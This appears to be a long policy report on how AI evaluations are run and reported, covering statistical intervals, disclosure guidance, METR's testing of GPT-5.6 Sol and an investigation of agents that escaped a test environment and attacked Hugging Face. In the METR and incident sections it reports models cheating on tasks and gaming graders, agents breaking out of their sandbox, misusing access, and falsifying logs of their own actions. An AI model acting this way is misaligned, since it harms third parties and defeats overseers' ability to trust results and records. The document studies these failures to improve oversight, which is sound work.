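| A tag giving the purpose of each run | Whether the published score came from the final test or from a trial run |

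Evaluators should also record the prompts and settings they tried and rejected. The Network warns against tuning prompts on the questions used for the final score, which it considers one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a starting point, it suggests using two to five questions for exploration, 70 to 80 percent for tuning and 20 to 30 percent for the reported result.

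That split works badly on a short test. Anthropic's private biology test had 33 questions, so the reported score would be based on only seven to ten of them. The Network says the percentages are a rule of thumb and that the absolute number of questions usually matters more. A checker should therefore ask whether the tester kept the two sets separate and how many questions were left for the final score.

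The guide also covers evaluation awareness, which STREAM's criteria omit. If a model states during a test that it thinks it is being evaluated, the evaluator should report this and discuss how it might affect the result. The Network cautions that a model may recognise a test without saying so, and that measuring this unspoken awareness is an open research problem. A report that no awareness was observed is therefore useful only if it also explains how the evaluators looked for it.

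Almost every instruction in the guide is worded as a "should", and the Network leaves open what an evaluator with limited resources should do first. An evaluator who kept no grader logs could cite a limited budget, and the guide provides no clear basis for calling the missing logs a failure.

### What to share, and with whom

The Canadian institute's post is broader than the other two documents. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, which takes its name from the government department Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, applies to developers, governments, independent researchers and outside testing firms alike. It covers any evaluation of a language model or a system built on one, automated or not, and deals with reporting more than with how to run the test. At a minimum, evaluators should report:

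1. the purpose of the evaluation and the uses it is meant to inform;
2. the method, including what they measured and how;
3. the model or system they tested, with its version and settings;
4. the uncertainty in the result and the limits on how to interpret it;
5. any conflicts of interest.

In its item on conflicts of interest, ISED wants evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer so that readers can decide whether they need an independent test. This is a useful addition because a test score may look the same whether a developer's own staff, a paid contractor or a government laboratory produced it. Evaluators can make the disclosure in a sentence, and readers can often check it.

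ISED would maximise transparency by default, but it accepts that different audiences need different levels of detail. The public should get enough to understand the result without learning how to misuse the model. Trusted actors, such as governments and independent oversight bodies, can receive more sensitive material under controls. Developers may need the full findings so that they can fix any vulnerabilities. For example, an outside team that finds a way past a model's cyber safeguards could publish how often the attack worked, give the method to a government institute, and send the exact prompts to the developer.

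The post gives three reasons for withholding information. Some test questions contain dangerous material, such as instructions for making a weapon or attacking a computer system. Details of adversarial testing could give attackers a method to copy. Published questions can also leak into later models' training data. ISED thinks evaluators may have to hold back a large share of a test to prevent this, because developers can also generate new training data from the released questions. A recent example of withholding is DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI developed with the US Center. A Scale executive told FedScoop that keeping the data private was key to trusting its results.

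Evaluators who withhold a dataset should still explain how they built and validated it, and could add invented sample questions. ISED does not include commercial secrecy among its reasons for withholding information, although the Seoul commitments allow companies to rely on it. A developer that left out its model version to protect a product plan might therefore meet its Seoul commitments without fully following the Canadian guidance. A report could make omissions easy to check by giving the reason for each one and naming the body that received the missing detail.

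### How much a score of 83 out of 100 establishes

ISED illustrates statistical uncertainty with a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 74 to 89 percent. The interval matters because the 100 questions are a sample from a much larger set of similar questions that the tester could have asked.

ISED does not name its method, but the Wilson formula gives the same range. If *p* is the share of correct answers, *n* is the number of questions and *z* is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval, the two ends are:

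**[p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] ÷ [1 + z²/n]**

For 83 out of 100, *p* is 0.83 and *z*² is about 3.84. The midpoint is (0.83 + 0.0192) ÷ 1.0384, or about 0.818. The margin is the part after the plus-or-minus sign divided by the same 1.0384, or about 0.073. The interval runs from 74.5 to 89.1 percent. For a second model that answers 87 correctly, the same steps give a midpoint of 0.856, a margin of 0.066, and an interval from 79.0 to 92.2 percent.

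The more familiar formula, *p* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), gives 75.6 to 90.4 percent for the first model, which is close to Wilson's interval. But it is unreliable when the success rate is near zero or 100 percent, and such results are common in tests of dangerous abilities. If a model solves none of 20 hacking tasks, Wilson's formula gives an interval of zero to 16 percent, while the familiar one gives zero to zero, as though the tester had proved that the model could never succeed.

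The intervals for 83 and 87 overlap heavily, and ISED concludes that there might be no statistical reason to believe that one model is better. This is a fair warning against ranking models on small differences, but the overlap doesn't show that the models are equal. If each model had answered a separate set of 100 questions, the 95 percent interval for the difference between them would run from about 6 points in the first model's favour to 14 points in the second's, so the data would be compatible with no difference or a large one.

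Two models' intervals can overlap even when the difference between their scores is statistically significant. A model that answers 93 of 100 questions correctly has a Wilson interval from 86.3 to 96.6 percent, which overlaps with the interval for a model that answers 83. Yet the interval for the difference runs from about 1 to 19 points, which excludes zero. This happens because each model's interval allows for chance error in its own score, and the two scores are unlikely to have large errors in opposite directions.

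Overlap between the intervals is an even poorer guide when both models answer the same questions, as they usually do on a benchmark. Some questions are hard for every model, which widens both intervals without affecting the comparison. The comparison depends on the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. Suppose the models score 83 and 87, and the second gets everything right that the first does, plus four more questions. If the two were equally able, a split as lopsided as four to nil would happen by chance one time in eight. If they instead differed on 24 questions and the second model got 14 of those right, the scores would be the same, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than half the time.

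If the second model scores 89 by answering the same 83 questions correctly as the first model and six more, the chance falls to one in 32. Most researchers would call that significant, although the two intervals overlap from 81.4 to 89.1 percent. A reader needs item-level results to make this comparison, because the totals don't show how often the models disagreed.

SecureBio's narrow margin on the virology test applied only to a fixed set of questions. NIST's *New Report*, which introduces the statistical publication NIST AI 800-3, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set from accuracy across all similar questions, and notes that two models may differ significantly only on the fixed set. The Canadian example concerns all similar questions, as do most safety decisions, because attackers will not limit themselves to the questions in a benchmark.

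This affects compliance when a developer justifies keeping its old safeguards by saying that a new model is "not significantly better" than the last one. That may only mean that the test had too few questions to detect an improvement. Guidance could require the developer to report the largest improvement that the data can't exclude, which is about 14 points for scores of 83 and 87 on separate question sets.

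### Writing guidance for one commitment

Suppose a developer promises to test every frontier model for dangerous cyber ability before release. Unless the promise defines its terms, the developer might treat an upgraded version as the same model, count a short quiz as a test, or say that a preview for selected customers was not a release. The invented guidance below settles those points in advance.

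| Element | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Artifact | The developer writes a cyber evaluation report for each release and a test plan dated before the first scored run. It keeps the full logs for five years. |
| Models covered | The promise applies to every model above the computing level in the developer's framework, and to any later version with more training or new tools. |
| Required fields | The report describes the attacker and abilities of concern, the tests and number of tasks, the tools, attempts and computing budget, the safeguards in force, the refusals, the scores with intervals, any cheating or signs of test awareness, any conflicts of interest, the result that triggers action, and the decision. |
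| Model version | The report identifies both the tested and the released version. If they differ, the developer lists the changes and repeats a subset of tests, named in the plan, on the released version. |
| Date | The developer finishes the tests and signs the report at least five working days before anyone outside the company can use the model, including preview customers. |
| Signatories | The head of evaluations certifies that the report includes every planned test. The executive who approves the release certifies that he or she read it first. |
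| Audience | The public gets the results, dates, versions and decision. A named government institute also gets the withheld methods and a sample of transcripts. Staff who repair the safeguards get the full findings. |

The Network's guide and the ISED post supply many of these fields. They do not include the dates and signatures, because neither document concerns release decisions. Five working days is arbitrary, but an outsider cannot check a deadline without a number. Two people sign because the person who ran the tests may not know when the executive saw the results, and the executive may not know whether the testers left out a result.

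The guidance also has to define failure. The developer breaks the promise if any of the following happens:

- It releases a covered model without a report, or signs the report late.
- It tests a different version and neither lists the changes nor repeats the subset.
- It leaves out a planned test or a required field without giving an accepted reason and naming who received the missing information.
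- It cannot produce the logs when the government institute asks for them.
- The result reaches the trigger, and the developer releases the model without the safeguards its framework requires.

A developer that promised to test for a dangerous ability has not broken that promise just because its model scores high. A high score may mean that the test worked. If the guidance treated high scores as failures, testers would have a reason to choose tests that are less likely to reveal the ability, or to make little effort to draw it out.

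The trigger needs to be as precise as the date. Suppose the plan calls for stronger safeguards at 88 percent, and the model solves 83 of 100 tasks. The score is below the trigger, but the upper end of its confidence interval is 89.1 percent, so a developer that has promised to act unless it can rule out 88 percent would have to add the safeguards. If the model solved 332 of 400 tasks, which is also 83 percent, the upper end would be 86.4 percent and the developer would not have to add them. A rule based on the upper end therefore gives the developer a reason to run a larger test, unlike a rule based on the score alone.

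An outsider could apply most of this guidance without special expertise. If the public report was signed on 3 June and the first customers had access on 1 June, the developer broke the promise, whatever the score. A specialist would still have to judge whether the tasks resembled real attacks.

### Detailed rules or general principles

The invented guidance is much more detailed than a promise to test "appropriately", which makes reports from different companies easier to compare. But the detail may also lead staff to focus on completing the form. A writer in Corporate Compliance Insights describes how organisations become good at showing that they completed an assessment, but not that they assessed the right risk. As with STREAM, a developer could fill in every field for a test that was far too easy. Automated tests add to this risk because, as the Network warns, they can lead evaluators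 to favour whatever a machine can mark easily.

Detailed rules also go out of date. If guidance named one benchmark, developers would still have to run it after it had saturated. ISED worries that overly rigid standards could encourage gaming or limit innovation. In comments on another NIST draft, about testing AI systems in general, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce similarly argued that voluntary standards can adapt to rapid technological change. In *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include the large developers, instead asked for separate detailed guidance for advanced general-purpose AI, partly because some common methods of verifying software are often not feasible for large models.

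General principles last longer, but it is hard to show that anyone has failed to meet them. ISED's overall aim is for evaluators to provide enough information for others to understand, trust and responsibly use the results, which nearly any developer could claim to have done. The EU's Code of Practice also relies on general terms such as "appropriate" and "state of the art". In August, NIST (2026) released a draft framework called TEVV-Athlon, which organisations can customise to suit very different AI systems. That flexibility makes sense for a framework that has to cover both a medical classifier and a chatbot, but if each organisation chooses its own measures, an outsider has less to compare.

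Some reporting requirements will become outdated faster than others. Version identifiers, dates, signatures, logs and lists of planned tests will mean the same thing in five years, so there is little reason to leave them to a developer's discretion. The choice of test will become outdated quickly, so guidance could instead set a principle, such as using tasks hard enough to distinguish a dangerous model from a safe one, and require the developer to justify its choice in writing before testing begins. An outside specialist could then accept or reject the justification, so a developer could still fail to meet this more flexible requirement.

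## METR's 2026 examinations: why transcripts and run records matter

A summary score depends partly on decisions testers make after the model has finished, such as whether a correct answer counts if the model cheated to get it. In June 2026, METR published a test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in which that decision alone changed the result more than twentyfold. In August, it published an investigation of OpenAI agents that had attacked another company during an evaluation. In both cases, the transcripts provided the most useful evidence.

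### Three results from the same runs

METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that the model completes half the time. A task's length is how long it would take a skilled person. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that the time horizon does not measure how long the model can keep running. A model with a two-hour horizon might finish a two-hour task in ten minutes.

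To estimate the horizon, METR gives the model software tasks of many lengths and fits a curve to its successes and failures. If *t* is the time a person needs and *h* is the horizon, the curve has this form:

**P(success) = 1 ÷ [1 + (t/h)^β]**

The exponent β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half. For a strong model, the estimate of *h* depends heavily on the longest tasks, because the model solves nearly all the short ones.

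GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some of these tasks. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using methods the task forbids, to get a better result. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. It then calculated the horizon in three ways:

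| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated horizon (95 percent interval) | What the treatment assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's standard rule | 11.3 hours (5 to 40) | The model could not have solved the task honestly |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) | The model would have done about as well on these attempts as on similar ones |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | The cheating shows the ability that the task was meant to test |

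An invented example shows how the rule affects the estimate. A model makes ten attempts at 16-hour tasks, solving four honestly, cheating on four and failing two. Its success rate is 40 percent if cheating counts as failure, 67 percent if the testers discard those attempts, and 80 percent if cheating counts as success. The first rate suggests a horizon below 16 hours, and the other two suggest a longer one.

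None of the three assumptions is safe. A model may cheat because it cannot solve the task honestly, or because cheating is quicker than an honest solution it could have found. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the interval reaches 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. The 270-hour figure was far outside the range in which METR trusts its tasks. METR considered none of the three numbers a robust measurement.

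A reader who saw only one of the two numbers could easily draw the wrong conclusion. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not meet the Critical threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's framework. It relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI's legal and communications staff also had to approve METR's post. METR reports that the review changed none of its conclusions, but acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that depended on non-public information. It warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

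### What a reader needs to notice the problem

Suppose a developer ran the same test itself and published only "11.3 hours". The number could be accurate, and a reader would have no reason to doubt it. To notice how fragile it was, the reader would need:

- **The scoring rule.** It should define cheating and state how the testers scored it.
- **The treatment of excluded runs.** The developer should give their number for each task, because losing ten runs on short tasks matters much less than losing every run on the longest ones.
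- **The number of attempts.** If a model tried a task six times and the testers discarded five attempts, the result for that task depends on one run.
- **The transcripts.** The other three items cover only the cheating that the testers found.

A reader could use the first three to recalculate the score under another rule. The reader should also get the exact instructions, since METR believes the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

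### Cheating in older transcripts

Evaluators had found cheating in transcripts before GPT-5.6 Sol. In *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (late 2025), Hamin and Edelman of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) described a search of transcripts from CAISI's past evaluations. There were too many to read by hand, so CAISI built a review tool with Inspect, an open-source framework for running evaluations, and used language models as the reviewers. People then validated each case of successful cheating that CAISI reported.

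The search found two kinds of cheating. In "solution contamination", a model finds the answer, for example in an online walkthrough. In "grader gaming", it exploits a weakness in the automatic scoring. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, models solved the task by cheating in at least 0.3 percent of runs. On the coding test SWE-bench Verified, the figures were at least 0.1 percent for contamination and 0.2 percent for grader gaming. The highest rate was 4.8 percent, on CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, where some models crashed the target server instead of exploiting the intended vulnerability.

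Most of these rates are too low to change a score much, although they are lower bounds and combine results from different models. The CVE-Bench rate could matter. If a model appeared to solve 24 percent of the tasks and had cheated on 4.8 percent, a fifth of its apparent successes would come from cheating.

Rare cheating is also easy to miss. If 0.3 percent of transcripts contain cheating, someone who reads 100 at random has about a 26 percent chance of seeing a case, and would have to read about 1,000 for a 95 percent chance. NIST therefore warns that spot checks may not be enough, and encourages evaluators to describe how they reviewed their transcripts. A developer's statement that it found no cheating means little unless it also says how many transcripts the developer checked and how.

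Transcripts can also show that a score is too low. When the UK's AI Security Institute analysed its own transcripts, it found that several agents often gave up on difficult tasks. About 30 percent of their messages included words to the effect that the task was impossible with the information provided. Two agents used a tool in fewer than half their turns, although they were instructed to use one every turn.

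### The records from the Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark called ExploitGym escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes which records the researchers received and how their conclusions changed as they received more.

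METR had planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but spent six, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. It started the first visit with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, and later received about 200 more. Late on the last day, it received the full contents of an unauthorised message board that the agents had used, which came to 1.2 million entries, or more than 70,000 messages and files.

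METR tested whether the transcripts were complete by taking 100 random messages from the message board and looking for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and METR could find the agent responsible for only three of those. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered about 30 percent of the attack activity. OpenAI had selected the transcripts by searching for signs of intrusion, and had at first decided not to assemble a broader set because that would take substantial time.

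For the third visit, OpenAI used a simple search rule, which the investigators could inspect, to select nearly 1,200 transcripts. The investigators already had some of these. In the combined set of about 1,300, they traced 99 of 100 sampled messages to an agent that had written or probably written them. They estimated that they now had slightly over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board. Other outside reviewers could use this method whenever two separate records cover the same events.

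Wijk and colleagues established from these records that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. Roughly 95 percent of the agents ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. The transcripts included the agents' raw chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts, so the investigators could also study the agents' motives. They concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it.

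In the largest set, agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7 percent. Every case the investigators found was a small, obvious test, but they could not rule out subtler cases. A transcript is therefore strong evidence of what a model did only if the model could not alter it.

The ExploitGym results would not have alerted anyone to the attack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

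### What the investigators could not check

OpenAI limited METR's investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July and to seven questions, such as which models took part and whether the agents concealed their actions. The investigation did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the security breach, or OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies. The investigators spoke with nine OpenAI researchers and could request data, but they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the main model involved. A statutory auditor of the kind Illinois law provides for might be able to require records that METR could only request.

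The transcripts also lacked a time for each action. The investigators estimated the times from moments when an agent had seen a clock, and OpenAI supplied exact times for 20 actions as a check. Most estimates were close, but a few could be wrong by hours. They are accurate enough to follow the attack over several days, but might not establish whether a particular warning came before a particular decision.

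The volume of material was the most serious limitation. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, so the investigators had to delegate most of the reading to AI agents. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. They produced more than a thousand pages of analysis and made mistakes that people did not notice for some time. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart. The reviewing agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reviewing. The investigators saw no specific case of lying, but were not confident they would have detected it.

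OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report. It let the investigators quote only 30 extracts from the agents' reasoning verbatim, and they paraphrased others. The investigators state at the start of the report that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends this kind of statement, but it would give developers much narrower redaction rights.

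METR took no payment, but it used roughly $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI. The investigators acknowledge that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future and that this affected some drafting and editing decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

### How OpenAI's account compares

OpenAI published its own report on the same day. The investigators had not seen it and did not check its claims. OpenAI drew on their work, so agreement between the two accounts does not fully confirm either one.

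The accounts differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI calls attempts to look up solutions online a primary driver of the incident, while Wijk and colleagues think the agents cared more about the scorer. The difference is mostly one of emphasis, since OpenAI also acknowledges that most agents already had the correct answer and kept going because they thought the scorer would reject it. But it affects the choice of remedy, because keeping answer keys off the internet would not stop an agent that is trying to find out how it will be marked.

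OpenAI's account covers a longer period, from May to late July, and includes decisions outside the investigators' scope. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using a message board and getting forbidden internet access. According to OpenAI's technical report, a security alert on 27 June led staff to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call team advised against stopping it. OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July, after an outage and repairs. It found evidence linking its agents to the Hugging Face breach only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had announced the breach.

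These are the most important facts in either report for judging whether test results governed decisions, and OpenAI's statements are the public's only evidence for most of them. OpenAI also says that its chain-of-thought monitors were not running on these evaluations, and that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. An outsider would need the transcripts, the monitor's settings and its false-alarm rate to test that claim.

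Neither report gives the exact prompt. Forlini (2026) points out in the Fortune article *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's report omits it. Wijk and colleagues say only that the instructions limited agents to one intended vulnerability and told them other approaches would fail. This is a significant gap because METR thinks prompts affect cheating.

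Hugging Face had published its own account in July, with code and evidence from its systems. This third source is useful because it comes from the victim. For example, it supports the date the attack ended, since Hugging Face reports cutting off access on 13 July and the transcripts show the agents losing access then.

### Written assurances from the developer

A test transcript won't reliably show some facts about a model, such as whether the developer trained it on the test's tasks or trained it to keep suspicious thoughts out of its written reasoning. An evaluator can ask the developer to answer such questions in writing. These assurances come from the developer, unlike the third-party attestations that STREAM accepts.

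OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist" for METR's evaluation of GPT-5 in 2025. The answers made METR (2025) more confident that its measurements were not misleading. METR's later report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max found no risk-critical changes to the model's architecture or training incentives, a finding that test scores alone could hardly support. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI again updated its answers to a METR questionnaire.

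The public could not judge the GPT-5 assurances because the published report left out their specific language. Lucas Sato of METR listed this among the redactions and wrote that none of them affected the conclusions. But as with an attestation, readers need the wording to judge how much an assurance establishes. An employee or a later investigation could disprove "We did not train this model on any of these 200 tasks", but not a vague claim like "We followed good practice".

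An assurance is stronger when the evaluator can test part of it. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted. The investigators could not confirm this from OpenAI's systems, but they read parts of the transcripts and noticed no sign of redaction. An unchecked assurance depends on the company's honesty, but it is still better than no assurance because it puts a specific claim on record.

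### What a run record should contain

A run record documents one attempt at one task. The entries below are invented.

| Field | Example entry | Why a reviewer needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Snapshot 0612-B; not the released version | To tell whether the result applies to the product |
| Settings | Prompt file 7; high reasoning effort; task 41, attempt 3 of 6 | To repeat the run and see whether the prompt ruled out cheating |
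| Tools | Command line and package installer; internet access forbidden | To tell permitted actions from forbidden ones |
| Safeguards active | Refusal training removed; output filter off; reasoning monitor on | To interpret refusals, and to know whether anyone was watching |
| Budget | Limit of 8 million tokens; stopped at the limit | To see whether the model failed or ran out of resources |
| Transcript | Full file with a time for each action; 14 minutes missing after a restart | To see how the model got its result |
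| Score | Automatic score: pass. Final score: fail, under cheating rule 3 | To recalculate the result under another rule |
| Reviewer notes | AI reviewer flagged step 212; a named employee read steps 200 to 260 and agreed | To know who changed the score and on what evidence |

Product names are too vague for the first field because one name can cover several models. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 covers gpt-5-main, gpt-5-thinking and smaller versions of each, among others. When asked about METR's report, Sato confirmed that METR had tested gpt-5-thinking and agreed that it would have been good to specify this.

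The developer should store transcripts where the model under test cannot reach them. In the July incident, some agents edited log files inside their own test environments, but this did not affect the transcripts that the investigators read, because a different system had recorded them. The developer should also document any gaps in the transcripts. The investigators estimated that restarts had erased the record of 3 to 4 percent of the agents' activity after they found the message board.

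Even perfect records of individual runs can mislead if some runs are missing. The developer should keep a numbered list of every run it starts, including those that crash. For example, if it started 240 runs, it might have scored 201, marked 27 as cheating and lost 12 to crashes, and a reviewer can check that these add up to 240. According to The Decoder, METR also wants companies to keep systematic logs of incidents in which agents misbehave, and to have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones or at least review the findings.

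### Objections to sharing the records

Transcripts can contain private information. Most test tasks use invented people and companies, but the agents in the July incident obtained real passwords and private data. A developer can replace these with labels, such as "user 1" and "password 1", and note each replacement, so the reviewer can still follow what happened. If the originals matter, the reviewer can read them at the developer's offices, as the METR team did.

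The record of a successful cyber test may also serve as instructions for an attack, and a model's raw reasoning may reveal trade secrets about its training. The developer can show such transcripts to a trusted reviewer instead of publishing them. OpenAI let the METR team read more than a thousand unredacted transcripts but tightly limited what the team could quote. The public then has to trust the reviewer, so the reviewer should publish the terms of access along with the findings.

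Published transcripts could also spoil a test. CAISI caught models looking up walkthroughs online, and a transcript of a successful run is effectively a walkthrough. While a test is in use, the developer could publish each task's score and the number of runs it marked as cheating, but give the transcripts only to reviewers. It could publish the transcripts after retiring the test. Regulators can receive some material in the meantime, such as the sample outputs that the EU Code of Practice requires.

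The volume of material is harder to deal with. Few reviewers could afford $400,000 of computing for a single investigation, and the METR team found that AI reviewers make serious mistakes. CAISI has people confirm every case the tool reports, which removes false alarms but does not show how many cases the tool missed.

A reviewer could estimate how many cases the tool misses by planting transcripts with known cheating among the real ones. If the tool caught 45 of 50 planted cases, or 90 percent, a detected rate of 4.5 percent would suggest a true rate of about 5 percent. That estimate would be too low if real cheating were harder to spot than the planted examples, so people should also read a random sample of the transcripts the tool cleared.

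## Anthropic's risk reports: connecting test results to a decision

Even complete run records can't show why a company released a model after testing it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has promised to publish that reasoning. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a rewrite of the company's safety framework that took effect on 24 February 2026, introduced two documents, the Frontier Safety Roadmap and the risk report.

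### What the new documents must contain

The roadmap lists Anthropic's goals for improving security, safeguards, alignment (getting models to behave as intended) and policy work. Employees and the board see the whole roadmap, and the public sees a redacted version. Anthropic says it will publicly grade itself on these goals but calls them "not hard commitments". GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports Anthropic's view that falling short would "reflect poorly" on the company.

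Anthropic keeps a dated log of changes to the roadmap. On 5 May 2026 it moved the deadline for the first phase of its "moonshot" security research from 15 May to 30 September, because it had decided to put the resources into another goal. The policy allows this, although Anthropic has promised to try not to weaken a goal just because it can't reach it. Outsiders can see that the deadline was postponed, but they can't tell whether the work was already behind schedule.

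Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months. The report covers every publicly available model and any internal model that poses significantly more risk. For each kind of catastrophe, Anthropic must give its test results and other evidence, describe its safeguards and how well they work, and estimate the risk that remains. It must then explain whether the benefits justify that risk. If its case depends heavily on the argument that competitors' models would pose much the same danger anyway, the report must be approved by both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of the company's directors.

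A system card, by contrast, comes out with a new model and mainly describes that model. If the model is significantly more capable than any Anthropic has already analysed, Anthropic must also publish an analysis of the new risks, which it may include in the system card. Claude Opus 5.5 came out on 22 September 2026, but the latest risk report covered events only up to 15 July, so anyone checking the release needs both the risk report and the system card.

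Each risk report must also disclose where Anthropic's practice departed from what it described in the previous report. The August report disclosed a serious departure. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the bioweapon filters were missing from contractors' exchanges for eleven months, and Anthropic downgraded the safety verdict it had given itself in February. Readers of the February report had little chance of discovering the gap.

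### Who reviews a risk report

Anthropic's experts draft the report, and other employees criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate. They send the report and the criticism to the board and the Trust.

Anthropic must get outside review of a report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has redacted the public version so heavily that readers could not judge the conclusion. A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic decides it has crossed the threshold for automating AI research. When Anthropic concludes that no model has crossed that threshold, it therefore does not have to get outside review of that conclusion.

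Since April the Trust has been able to request a review in any case. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the Trust did not request one for the August report, and he thinks it should next time.

When a review is compulsory, its terms are fairly strong. The reviewer can have no financial interest in Anthropic and receives a report with only legally necessary redactions. Anthropic asks the reviewer for public comments within 30 days and can't stop the reviewer from criticising it, as long as nothing confidential is disclosed. The reviewer also assesses whether the public redactions are reasonable.

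Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, allows the company to redact material for reasons that include complying with the law and protecting trade secrets, public safety or privacy. Anthropic must disclose that each redaction exists and try to justify it briefly. It had already marked a missing appendix in the contents list of its February report.

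In the same revision, Anthropic stopped promising the unredacted report to all staff with regular clearance and now promises it to at least 200 people. It cites the sensitivity of some material and the company's growth. Under the policy, Anthropic still relies on employees to object if the public version hides too much, but fewer of them are now sure to have the unredacted version to compare it with.

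Under the policy, Anthropic still promises a third-party review of its procedural compliance roughly once a year. This review might be the most direct evidence that Anthropic followed its own rules, but the policy does not require the company to publish it.

### Claim one: no ability to replace weapons specialists

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons (a level called CB-1) but not with novel ones (CB-2). Version 3.4 of the policy, apparently the one in force at the time, defines the CB-2 threshold using a hypothetical team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs from leading programmes. A model crosses the threshold if it lets that team do, from start to finish, work that would require one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists if only the AI models of 2023 were available. The weapon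 must also be capable of causing harm at least comparable to COVID-19.

No test score is enough to answer that question, so Anthropic's staff have to weigh the evidence as a whole. They have had to do this since October 2024, when the company stopped tying its thresholds to prespecified evaluations because fixed tests could miss new dangers or lead to too much caution.

Anthropic bases its conclusion about Opus 5.5 largely on a comparison with Claude Mythos 5.1, released three weeks earlier. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and did not improve on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in the earlier model. The conclusion therefore depends on the one about Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had reached with some uncertainty, according to its *System Card* (2026) for that model.

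Comparing each model with the previous one risks the ratcheting that McCaslin and colleagues describe. The weaknesses the models share are better evidence than their overall similarity, because the threshold concerns a model's ability to replace a human expert, and Anthropic says these weaknesses limit that ability. They would be stronger evidence if Anthropic had written down beforehand which weaknesses it would treat as disqualifying.

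Anthropic's executive summary cites outside testing for its conclusion about AI research but not for this one. Outsiders would also struggle to repeat the work, because the released model has safeguards that restrict biological requests. Nobody can directly observe how the hypothetical team would have done with a 2023 model.

It is also unclear how much a different result would have changed what Anthropic did. For models that reach CB-2, Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections to more uses, identify the most worrying threat pathways and make recommendations to policymakers. It had already given Opus 5.5 what it calls expanded biological safeguards. If these are roughly the protections it would have applied at CB-2, the company acted cautiously, but the test result had little influence on the release.

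### Claim two: no doubling of progress

A model crosses the threshold for automated AI research if Anthropic's models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. A model also crosses the threshold if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that plausibly have a lot to do with automated research, and the trend looks likely to accelerate further.

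Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of progress in one. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and make their algorithms three times as efficient, so the effective scale of their models grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. At double the rate, it would grow by a factor of 9 × 9 = 81 in a year. Anthropic stresses that this is different from doubling researchers' productivity, because twice the input does not necessarily produce twice the progress.

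The new rate must be double both the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it has observed over at least three model generations without significant help from AI. The July revision addressed a case that earlier wording had left open, in which a chip shortage would have halved the pace of progress but AI brought it back to normal. Progress would then be twice as fast as it would have been without AI, but the threshold would not be crossed. Anthropic reasons that if the two effects kept cancelling out, progress would continue at the same pace rather than accelerate out of control.

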